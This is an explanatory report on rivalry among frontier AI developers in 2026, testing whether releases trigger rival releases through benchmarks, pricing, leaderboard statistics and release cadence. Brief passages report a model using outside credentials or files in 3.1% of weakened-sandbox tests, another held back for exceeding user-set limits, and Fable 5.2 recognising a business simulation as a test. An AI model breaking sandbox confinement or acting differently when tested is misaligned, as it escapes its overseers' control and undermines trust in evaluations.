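# Competition Among AI Developers and the Claim That Each Model Release Triggers the Next

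## What the claim says and how it could be tested

On October 28, 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a closely watched public ranking. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored higher. The Hindustan Times called it a "resounding response" in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work.

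Journalists and analysts commonly read such a sequence of releases as cause and effect. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026), Google's Gemini 3, launched in November 2025, "kicked off a flurry of model announcements", with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 following it. The trigger claim is that one company's release causes its rivals to release, build or spend sooner than they otherwise would. A stronger form adds that, in responding to one another, the companies all build faster and test less than any of them would alone. If releases do provoke releases, a company that holds a model back takes some pressure off its rivals, which matters for the calls for a slower pace that the heads of the leading companies made in September 2026. If the rival models would have come out anyway, holding a model back has little effect beyond the company's own sales.

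### Frontier models and the companies that make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that one system can write code, draft contracts and analyse data, whereas older AI products did one job each. Because the definition is relative, models quickly stop qualifying. OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, cost $6.24 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). By mid-November, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score for $1.01 per task, as Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

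Five American companies compete near the top. Anthropic makes the Claude family, in which Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable, and rank above Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in some reports) makes Grok. At the end of October, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put Carbon at 59 on the Intelligence Index, one point above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, two above GPT-6 Astra and nine above Meta's best model. Three weeks later, on a slightly revised index, Mynavi News reported scores of 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon. Anthropic lost the lead to Google and regained it within two weeks, and OpenAI's release did not take first place.

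Most of the Chinese competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* names DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Tencent and Xiaomi among the leading developers. Their models can come close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index when it launched in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy economist's comparison of two Chinese launches.

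### From training to release

A company trains a model, tests it and then releases it, and can speed up or slow down each stage. Early in training, the developer runs a huge quantity of text and other data through the model to produce a base model. Later training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), turns the base model into something people can use. The costs of these two parts can differ enormously. For DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, Taboga cites about $5.6 million for the base model, excluding earlier research, and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek supplied much of that evidence itself, and the proportions at American companies in 2026 may be quite different. Still, reworking an existing base model can cost far less than starting again, which makes a fairly quick response to a rival at least possible.

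Testing covers what the model can do, how it misbehaves and whether the safeguards hold. Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute and two other outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, tested the underlying model. Anthropic also ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine the model, and found that it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of the scenarios, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers publish such results in a system card, a document on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Some models are not released after testing. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users had set, according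 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*.

Developers release models in steps. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to specialists on September 30 and to all paying subscribers on October 13, as Focus.ua reported in *Google показала найкращу ШІ-модель у світі, але її отримають не всі*. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online on the day it announced the model and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, recommends recording four separate milestones for every model: announcement, hosted access, availability of the weights, and deployment by a given kind of user.

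Here, "release" means the date on which a company first lets outside customers or the public use a model. The choice of date might change which company seems to be responding to which. By this definition, Argon came out two days after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but dating it from its launch to subscribers would place it six days after Claude Haiku 5.5.

The wait between finishing a model and releasing it can also be long. Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026, having judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It released Fable 5, a general version with new safeguards, on June 9 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

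### Four versions of the trigger claim

Since a release comes at the end of all this, the statement that a rival's release speeds a company up can mean at least four things:

- The date version: a rival's release moves the release date of a model that the company has already built.
- The spending version: a rival's release raises the company's spending on its next model.
- The testing version: a rival's release shortens the company's safety testing.
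- The chain version: a rival's release starts a chain of responses that makes the whole industry faster than it would be without rivals.

The claim that one release changes the date of the next needs the least evidence, and insiders' accounts lend it some support. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after an internal "code red" over Gemini 3. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra. This is evidence that Anthropic was discussing a competitive motive, but not that it changed a release date. According to the same account, summarised in Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*, Anthropic was also assessing the model's safety and weighing the cost of new models against the profits that investors wanted to see before its stock market listing.

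Spending responses are slower and would not show up in a list of release dates. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google broke down internal divisions and consolidated its work on models, and its co-founder Sergey Brin returned to a day-to-day role. According to Mint's *How Google finally leapfrogged rivals with new Gemini rollout*, these changes gave Google a clear lead three years later. A rival's release can also create pressure to spend less. DeepSeek R1 seemed so cheap to train that investors wondered whether anyone needed as many chips, and Nvidia, the main supplier, lost 17% of its value over a few days.

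The obvious cases give mixed evidence for the testing version of the claim. Anthropic went from saying "no existing safeguards suffice" to releasing a public model in about two months, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it hurried or spent those months working productively on safeguards. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was competing hard for Anthropic's business customers. This shows that a company under pressure can still hold back a model, but the pressure may still have affected the tests OpenAI ran on other models.

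The chain version of the claim is the alarming one, and it combines two ideas: that companies with rivals move faster, and that they do so because they respond to each other's releases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a calibrated illustration of the first idea, in which three laboratories racing for commercial leadership get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research shares. This compares racing with coordinating, and such a race could speed up every laboratory even while none of them released anything. Evidence that rivalry speeds up the industry therefore does not yet show that each release triggers the next.

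### How a date can move while the pace stays the same

The date version of the claim does not imply the chain version, as a simple example shows. Suppose a company finishes training a new model every 180 days and normally holds each one for 60 days, partly to test it and partly to wait for a good moment to release it. After a rival launches an impressive model, the company starts holding its models for only 20 days. Each later model then comes out 40 days earlier than it would have, but the company still releases one every 180 days.

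Every later model reaches the public 40 days earlier than it otherwise would have. But the company still finishes a model every 180 days, so it still releases one every 180 days after the change. Only the first interval is shorter, with the hurried model coming out 140 days after its predecessor. An observer who saw just that gap would conclude that the company had sped up by more than a fifth. Because the company can't hold a model for less than zero days, it can gain at most 60 days in total this way, however many rivals appear.

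In this example the date version is true and the chain version false. (If the missing 40 days came out of testing, the testing version is true as well, which would be bad news for safety even at an unchanged pace.)

Moving a release date changes the pace of development only if it also affects when later models start training. Earlier sales might pay for more chips. Rivals might learn from the released model, or train their own on its outputs, a technique called distillation that American companies accuse Chinese ones of using. Distillation would make one release cause another without any competitive pressure. But early release can also slow a developer down, because customers use up computing power. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 after demand exceeded its capacity. The chain version of the claim doesn't require release dates to move, since every company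 might spend more for fear of the others and still launch each model on the day it had planned.

### Other explanations for the same dates

Releases can cluster without any of them causing another, because a new generation of chips or a training method that everyone adopts around the same time can affect several companies at once. *Racing to Release* (2026) applies a standard statistical control for such common causes to derivative models, the variants that developers build from open-weight models and post on the sharing platform Hugging Face. The study controls for the month in which the base model came out, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all of that month's models. Denser competition was still associated with less recognition from the community in 10 of the 12 months examined. However, the study measured recognition rather than release speed. The method also needs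 many releases per month, and the handful of frontier developers do not release enough models.

The leading laboratories also ship "on different calendars", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, and each release date in the autumn exchange has a plausible explanation that involves no rival model. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on the day its parent company reported quarterly results, and said it had improved the model using feedback on Argon, which was two weeks older, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 shortly before its expected stock market debut. OpenAI had scrapped one update, paused and restarted training on its most capable systems, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These explanations don't rule out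 a response to rivals. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived days before Anthropic's debut, and a launch meant to spoil that debut would be a competitive move, though one aimed at a share sale.

Releases can also fall close together by coincidence. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* of 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and adds at least 10 to 12 from the big American laboratories. That is nearly one a day, so almost any release has some rival's release close behind it. The tally includes minor variants. A list of only each company's best model would be much shorter, and close releases on it would be stronger evidence that one prompted the other. Even so, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's in two days, though either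 might have shifted its release date.

People also fit the story to the dates afterwards. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported that OpenAI "answered" Gemini 4 Carbon by halving the price of its mid-tier model. But by the article's dates, OpenAI released that model on October 26, two days before Google announced Carbon, so it may have been responding to Argon or to no competitor at all.

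### The comparison nobody can observe

The claim that one release caused another depends on what the second company would have done if its rival had released nothing, and no one can observe this counterfactual. For example, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the leaderboard. Some commentators inferred that American companies hold back finished models to release when a competitor gains ground. Taboga accepts that the sequence fits this idea but adds that no public evidence confirms it. The sequence fits an ordinary launch plan just as well. Anthropic's launch schedule as of July 15 would settle the matter, but Anthropic has not published it.

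Even with precise data, it is hard to tell whether a release caused what followed it. Share prices are public and change by the minute, yet Taboga declines to treat the falls around the two Chinese launches as effects of those launches. The July 2026 window also included company earnings, a wider repricing of chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news might have deepened or cushioned the fall, so its size is not even an upper limit on the launch's effect.

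The missing comparison differs for each version of the claim. Testing the date version requires the launch date a company intended before its rival moved, the testing version requires its test plan from that time, and the spending version requires its budget. The chain version requires an entire industry without rivals, which has never existed, so it relies much more heavily on theory.

Several kinds of evidence can substitute for these missing facts. Company announcements show which rivals a developer compares itself with. Release dates show whether launches cluster more than chance would predict, and data on revenue and computing power show what a lead is worth. Case reports from insiders come closest to showing that a developer changed its plans. Economic models and experiments with simulated races represent the case in which a rival stays quiet. Safety records are relevant to the version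 of the claim about testing. Rarer evidence comes from the attempts to slow down in 2026, when for a few months companies said they wanted to go slower and outsiders could watch what their rivals did.

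## Company announcements and the claim to have the best model

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A table on the same page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as 61.2, lower than the scores of three Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1).

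Announcements are the most plentiful evidence about competition between AI developers, but companies write them to sell models. By the time a company publishes one, it has seen its results and decided which tests to report, which rivals to compare against and how to run each model. Although announcements name rivals, any inference from them about the race, including who is responding to whom, has to allow for those choices.

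### What goes into a launch

Companies choose their superlatives carefully. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November model, describes it as "our most capable model for technical work". The word "our" limits the comparison to Anthropic's own products, so no rival's release can make the statement false. OpenAI tends to compare its models with all others, but it made a narrower claim for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it believes is the best model in the world "for scientists". Its president, Greg Brockman, went much further at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, saying that in his personal view OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was more modest, calling Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark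 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). About a week later, Muse Spark 1.3 had a score of 48 on the Artificial Analysis index and the two leaders had 53, so Wang's description seems fair.

Anthropic's argument for Fable 5.2 rests mostly on a table of fourteen benchmarks, and a rival leads on only one of them (Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on a test of business workflows). For three of the fourteen, Anthropic printed no rival's score. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the table gives 76.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the two can't really be compared.

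Anthropic also left many of Fable 5.2's test results off the chart, most of which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists. On ProgramBench the new model scored 85.6%, below both its predecessor (87.6%) and the cheaper Opus 5.5 (91.2%). On PhysicianBench it fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise. That may well be right, but noise also produces gains, and a company has less reason to look for it in those. For its headline cybersecurity result, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one internal test, but said in a footnote that the two were roughly on par in its other evaluations, as Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) pointed out.

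The rivals a company chooses for comparison are a less reliable guide than they seem to which competitors influenced a release. In OpenAI's September table, the only Google model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line that Google sells on efficiency, and most of that model's cells are blank. GPT-5.2 is a clearer case. OpenAI released it in December 2025 after an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, but the promotional page for GPT-5.2 had no benchmark comparing the two models, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after "code red" Google threat alert*, an Ars Technica article reposted by aggregoctt. Anyone relying on that page alone would have missed the rival that mattered most. Companies also compare their models with the current leader whether or not that leader changed their plans, so it is just as easy to credit a rival that had no influence.

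Scores also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort usually improves results and always costs more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests at five settings, with the cost per task running from $1.42 at the lowest to $6.24 at the highest. Most of the scores in Anthropic's table come from each model's highest setting. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, though, Anthropic used "xhigh", one step below the maximum, and reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's launch figures, as reproduced in Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, give the same model 45.6%. The most likely explanation is that the companies chose different settings and that Fable 5.2 did worse when it reasoned for longer. Either figure puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, at 44.2%.

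Price is probably the part of a launch that a company can change fastest, and the announcements show what looks like a response to competitors' prices. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text by which companies bill) and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On November 9 Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and eight days later OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same. OpenAI very likely looked at Anthropic's prices first. But Gemini 4 Carbon had already launched at a lower price than GPT-6 Astra, as Mynavi News noted, so Anthropic and OpenAI may both have been responding to Google. Either way, a company can cut its prices without building anything sooner.

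### How several companies can lead at once

The simplest reason several companies can each truthfully claim to have the best model at something is that there are many benchmarks. In December 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compared the companies' own numbers for three recent launches. OpenAI led on abstract reasoning puzzles, with 54.2% against 45.1% for Google's best entry. Anthropic led on fixing real software bugs, with 80.9% against OpenAI's 80.0%. Google led on a broad set of expert-level questions, with 41.0% against OpenAI's 36.6%.

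Several companies could each claim to have the best model even if their models were equally good. Suppose four laboratories had identical models and chance alone decided which came first on each of ten unrelated benchmarks. Each laboratory would have about a 6% chance (0.75<sup>10</sup>) of leading on none of them, and there would be about a 78% chance that each of the four led on at least one. Real benchmarks overlap, which lowers the second figure somewhat, but companies can choose from far more than ten.

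Cost per task gives a second way to lead. These are the scores and estimated costs per task for the two November flagships, again from Tabletowo:

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | 72.8%, $60.05 | 78.3%, $2.89 |
| AutomationBench (business processes) | 51.4%, $4.64 | 52.4%, $0.83 |
| BenchCAD Core (3D parts from drawings) | 83.5%, $50.77 | 82.5%, $5.43 |
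| FrontierCode (changes to existing code) | 45.6%, $44.70 | 44.2%, $5.97 |
| Harvey LAB-AA (legal assignments) | 7.2%, $39.84 | 15%, $6.35 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work) | 73.3%, $45.21 | 77.1%, $7.15 |

Fable 5.2 scores higher in two rows and Astra in four, but Astra costs at most a fifth as much in every row. The two companies charge the same list prices for input and output, so the difference in cost must come mostly from how many tokens each model uses. The table also leaves out Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table, higher than both models.

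OpenAI based its headline on the first row. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes the test conditions. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable 5.2 at maximum, which makes Astra look better on cost if Fable would have done nearly as well at a lower setting. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard dropped nine on which Anthropic's safeguards had passed the request to an older model.

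OpenAI's lead on this benchmark does not depend on the nine excluded tasks. Fable 5.2's average over all 122 tasks would be 67.4% if it had scored zero on those nine and 74.8% if it had scored full marks, which is still below Astra's 78.3%. However, these scores can't be compared with older figures. OpenAI's September page gave GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, while the 5.2-point gain OpenAI announced in November implies about 73% for the same model. The November figure uses a measure that gives partial credit, and the September one presumably did not.

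When scores and costs both count, analysts often draw a cost-efficiency frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. A cheap, fairly good model and an expensive, excellent one can both be on it. A week after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told business customers that the model occupied "the majority" of this frontier on several evaluations. Mowshowitz found two settings of Fable 5.2 on the frontier for the Artificial Analysis index in November. Both statements can be true, and a buyer would still need to decide how much a few extra points are worth.

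Benchmark scores also depend on the harness, the code that feeds a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, a new high, and 97.7% with Anthropic's harness, compared with Astra's 98.6% on the equivalent test. Anthropic therefore leads with the standard harness, and OpenAI leads when the companies use their own. Changing the harness raised Fable 5.2's score by almost 19 points, far more than the 0.9-point gap between it and Astra.

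### What outside testers find

An independent index avoids some of these problems because one organisation runs every model in the same way, but that organisation still chooses the tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice within about a week, saying that the field was moving too fast to wait for the next full version. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed the scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Fable 5.1 led it by 66 to 61. Four days later Artificial Analysis dropped a science quiz on which the best models scored close to the maximum and added new tests, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that it added tests of command-line work and business automation, where Astra was strong, and the two models tied at 53.

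Neither model had changed. A five-point lead disappeared in a week because the testers gave other skills more weight. They had decent reasons, including stopping models from succeeding by memory. The share of questions kept secret from developers rose from 20% to 45% over the same revisions. But the revisions also mean that scores from different months can't be compared. By November GPT-6 Astra was back up to 57 under another version of the test, and its measured cost per task had risen from $3.26 to $6.24.

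The press does not always distinguish between these measures. After the GPT-6.2 launch, Tabletowo announced that OpenAI had regained the lead, based on OpenAI's benchmarks, although Fable 5.2 was still three points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Effort settings also affect the comparison. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2 a score of 62 at its "high" setting, so Anthropic's model matched OpenAI's model at its highest setting while running one or two settings below its own maximum.

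A second outside index, kept by the research group Epoch AI, also put Fable 5.2 first with 173.4, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon in second with 169.8, according to Mowshowitz. An overall ranking can still mislead a particular buyer. A law firm might prefer GPT-6.2 Astra, which passed twice as many of the legal assignments in the table above, though it still failed 85% of them.

Fable 5.2 did badly on Vending-Bench, an outside test in which Andon Labs has a model manage a simulated small business for a year. Mowshowitz recounts that Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test, treated supplier failures and customer complaints as possible traps, and ordered stock too cautiously to get bulk discounts. It also paid 40% more for its goods. A model's rank on such a test depends partly on how it reacts to being tested, not only on its ability.

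### The best of ten tries

Besides choosing among benchmarks, companies can train several variants of a model, test them all in private and announce the one that did best. Even if the variants are equally good, the winner will look better than it is.

The size of the effect can be calculated. Suppose a company tests ten variants of equal quality, and each measured score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed random error. The chance that one variant's error is below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so the chance that all ten are below *x* is Φ(*x*)<sup>10</sup>. The median error of the best score is the *x* at which this equals one half, so Φ(*x*) = 0.5<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.933, and *x* is about 1.5. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54. If the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of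 10 points, the best score will typically be about 15 points above the variants' true quality. With 27 variants, the median error is about 1.95 standard deviations.

In practice, variants differ in quality, so some of the gain is real. If the true differences between variants are as large as the measurement errors, about half of the winner's margin over the average variant reflects quality and the other half luck. New votes or tests after the release gradually remove the part due to luck.

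This became a public dispute over LMArena, a site where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart, which gives an idea of how much a company could gain by chance from testing many variants and publishing the best score.

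They also complained about unequal access to data, estimating that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site's contests and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Such data is useful for training a model to please the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a fixed set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

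LMArena's operators disputed several of the figures and replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked and that a company which tested fewer was not being treated unfairly. The point about submissions is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't answer the statistical objection. If there is no limit on variants, the published ranking will favour the developers with the resources to submit the most, and readers can't correct for this without knowing how many each developer tested.

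Earlier, Meta's LMArena leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was an experimental version tuned for conversation. It ranked second, while the version that people could download ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its policies after the episode. VentureBeat later wrote of "admissions of gaming benchmarks", and Meta rebuilt its AI operation around Wang.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has separate rankings for text, code and agents (models that carry out multistep tasks), and it seems to matter less in launches than it did. Google cited it prominently when it introduced Gemini 3 in November 2025. A year later PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described the Artificial Analysis index as the scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. The index uses standard tests instead of votes, so a pleasing style helps a model less, and its growing stock of secret questions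 makes memorising less useful. A company can still test its own variants on the public questions before choosing one, and outsiders don't know how many it tried.

### Naming a model that isn't out yet

On July 21, 2026, Google launched three small models and mentioned that it had started work on Gemini 4, with its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". (Pre-training is the stage that produces the base model.) Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) described the Gemini 4 news as possibly the biggest of the day. The timing was awkward because Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its planned June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). It is not obvious why a company would advertise a product that nobody can buy yet while trying to sell three others.

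Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) gives economists' standard account of how announcing a product early can affect competition. In its model, customers arrive one after another and each permanently chooses a technology. Each customer benefits when others use the same technology, as with telephones or computer operating systems. A new, incompatible technology will become available later. If nobody knows about it, everyone who arrives before then buys the old one, which becomes more attractive to later customers as its user base grows. If the seller announces the new technology early, some customers wait for it, so it has users from the first day, which can be enough to persuade later customers to choose it. The announcement can therefore decide which technology wins. It can also leave people worse off overall, because those who already bought the old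 technology are stuck on a network that has stopped growing.

This pattern applies only partly to AI models. Many customers pay by the month or by the token, and a developer can often send the same request to a different company's model after fairly small changes. One person's use of Claude also does little to directly benefit other users. The pattern applies better to large firms, which sign contracts, connect their internal data and train staff on one company's tools. A firm using Gemini might put off switching if it expected Gemini to catch up within months.

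Google was also addressing investors. On Alphabet's earnings call in the same week, an analyst asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how confident he was in Gemini's place at the frontier. Because its best new model was late, Google had a good reason to talk about the one after it. Farrell and Saloner's model doesn't include investors, so it is of little help in assessing this motive, which may have been the stronger one.

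Their theory also requires customers to know roughly how long the wait will be. Google gave no date, and outsiders guessed badly. After the July announcement, FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gave a median date of June 15, 2027 for general availability of the flagship Gemini 4, with a 10% chance of release before March 15. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to all its paying subscribers on October 13, 2026. OpenAI's releases were just as hard to predict. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that it might be the company's last major model for a while, since OpenAI had decided in August to slow its frontier development, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

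Preannouncements make it hard to test the trigger claim by comparing release dates. Rivals had known about Gemini 4 for ten weeks when Google gave the first version to specialists on September 30. OpenAI had also called Astra "our next model" in a technical report before launching it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A competitor that hurried because of Gemini 4 could have started in July and might even have released its own model first, in which case its release would look like the cause of Google's rather than a response to it.

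### How long a lead lasts

Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped LMArena for over six months in 2025. Leads on the Artificial Analysis index in 2026 have mostly been shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first at the start of January, in a near-tie with models from Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By early February Claude Opus 4.6 had replaced it, and The Decoder was already warning that a new OpenAI coding model might overtake Opus 4.6.

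Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with 64.9 points, about five ahead of the best model from any other company, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance* reported. Claude Opus 5 displaced it about six weeks later, and Fable 5.1 displaced Opus 5 in September. No model stayed at the top for more than about six weeks, but Anthropic held first place for three months, until the revised index produced the tie with GPT-6 Astra. The lead therefore changed much less often between companies than between models. Changes between companies are the better test of the claim that each release triggers the next, since a company that overtakes its own model isn't responding to a rival.

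The lead passed between companies in the autumn, and Gemini 4 Carbon held first place for only 12 days before Fable 5.2 took it. Carbon's one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 never meant much, because a change to the index's questions moved the gap between two models by five points in a week.

Fable 5.2 came out twelve days after Carbon, which is too little time to train and test a frontier model, and outside evaluators had tested Fable 5.2 before its release. Anthropic must therefore have built it before Carbon appeared. Carbon could still have affected the launch date or the price, and it did affect the benchmark table, where Anthropic added a column for it.

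## Release dates: how often, how close together, and what chance predicts

Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 came out twelve days apart. Whether that gap is suspiciously short depends on how often the companies release models anyway, and published counts differ widely.

### What each count includes

In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) found that seven major laboratories (the five American ones, DeepSeek and Moonshot) between them released a frontier model on average every 38 days in 2023, 29 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 and 8 days in 2026 up to July 16. The averages cover 67 flagship text and reasoning models. Segreto left out image and video models and counted models that a company launched together as one release.

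Wider definitions give much shorter gaps between releases. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report from an AI search service, counts 223 language models from ten laboratories since 2018, including minor versions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists 338 releases from January 2025 to October 2026, or about one every two days. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* has the widest count, with 59 models in September 2026, compared with 10 in January.

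In another set of figures, the median gap between major American releases was 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 11 by late April 2026. These figures are hard to check because they come without a list of the releases counted. But Epoch AI publishes a release date for every model in its capabilities index, which allows a similar count for the five American companies. The last column below gives the median gap between those dates, counting everything one company launched on the same day as one release.

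| Days between releases | Segreto (average) | Keenable (average) | Major American releases (median) | Epoch AI's table, five American companies (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 22 |
| 2024 | 29 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 13 |
| 2025 | 14 | 4.3 | 17 | 7 |
| 2026, part of the year | 8 | 3.9 | 11 | 9 |

Gaps between releases are far shorter in 2026 than in 2023 on every definition, but the year-to-year changes are much less consistent. The American median gaps rose in 2025, while the gaps in Epoch AI's table halved, probably because that table includes three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of Gemini 2.5 Flash from that year. The gaps in Epoch AI's table stopped shrinking in 2026. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis of the Artificial Analysis catalogue, also found a flat trend, with the major laboratories releasing about 20 models a month between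 November 2025 and August 2026.

Model names make it harder to decide what counts as a release. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 line consisted of Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon, which is one release or four depending on the definition. Willison (2026) noted that the comparison chart published with Neon left out Argon.

### Two companies sped up

The average gap between releases across the industry can shrink because more companies are releasing models, even if no company is working faster. If three companies each release a model every 56 days, the industry averages one about every 19 days. With seven such companies, it averages one every 8 days. Segreto calls this a composition effect and attributes to it much of the drop from 38 days to 8.

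The figures for individual companies are less dramatic, but two companies did speed up. In Segreto's data, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Google's gap widened in 2026. Segreto notes that part of the change can happen only once, because companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began to release them in smaller pieces.

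SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) reached a similar result with a stricter list that excludes point releases and minor updates. In the year to June 2026, it counted six major releases from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from DeepSeek and none from Meta. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's was flat until a burst in spring 2026, and DeepSeek's was steady. The zero for Meta is questionable, because Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, with a score slightly above that of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

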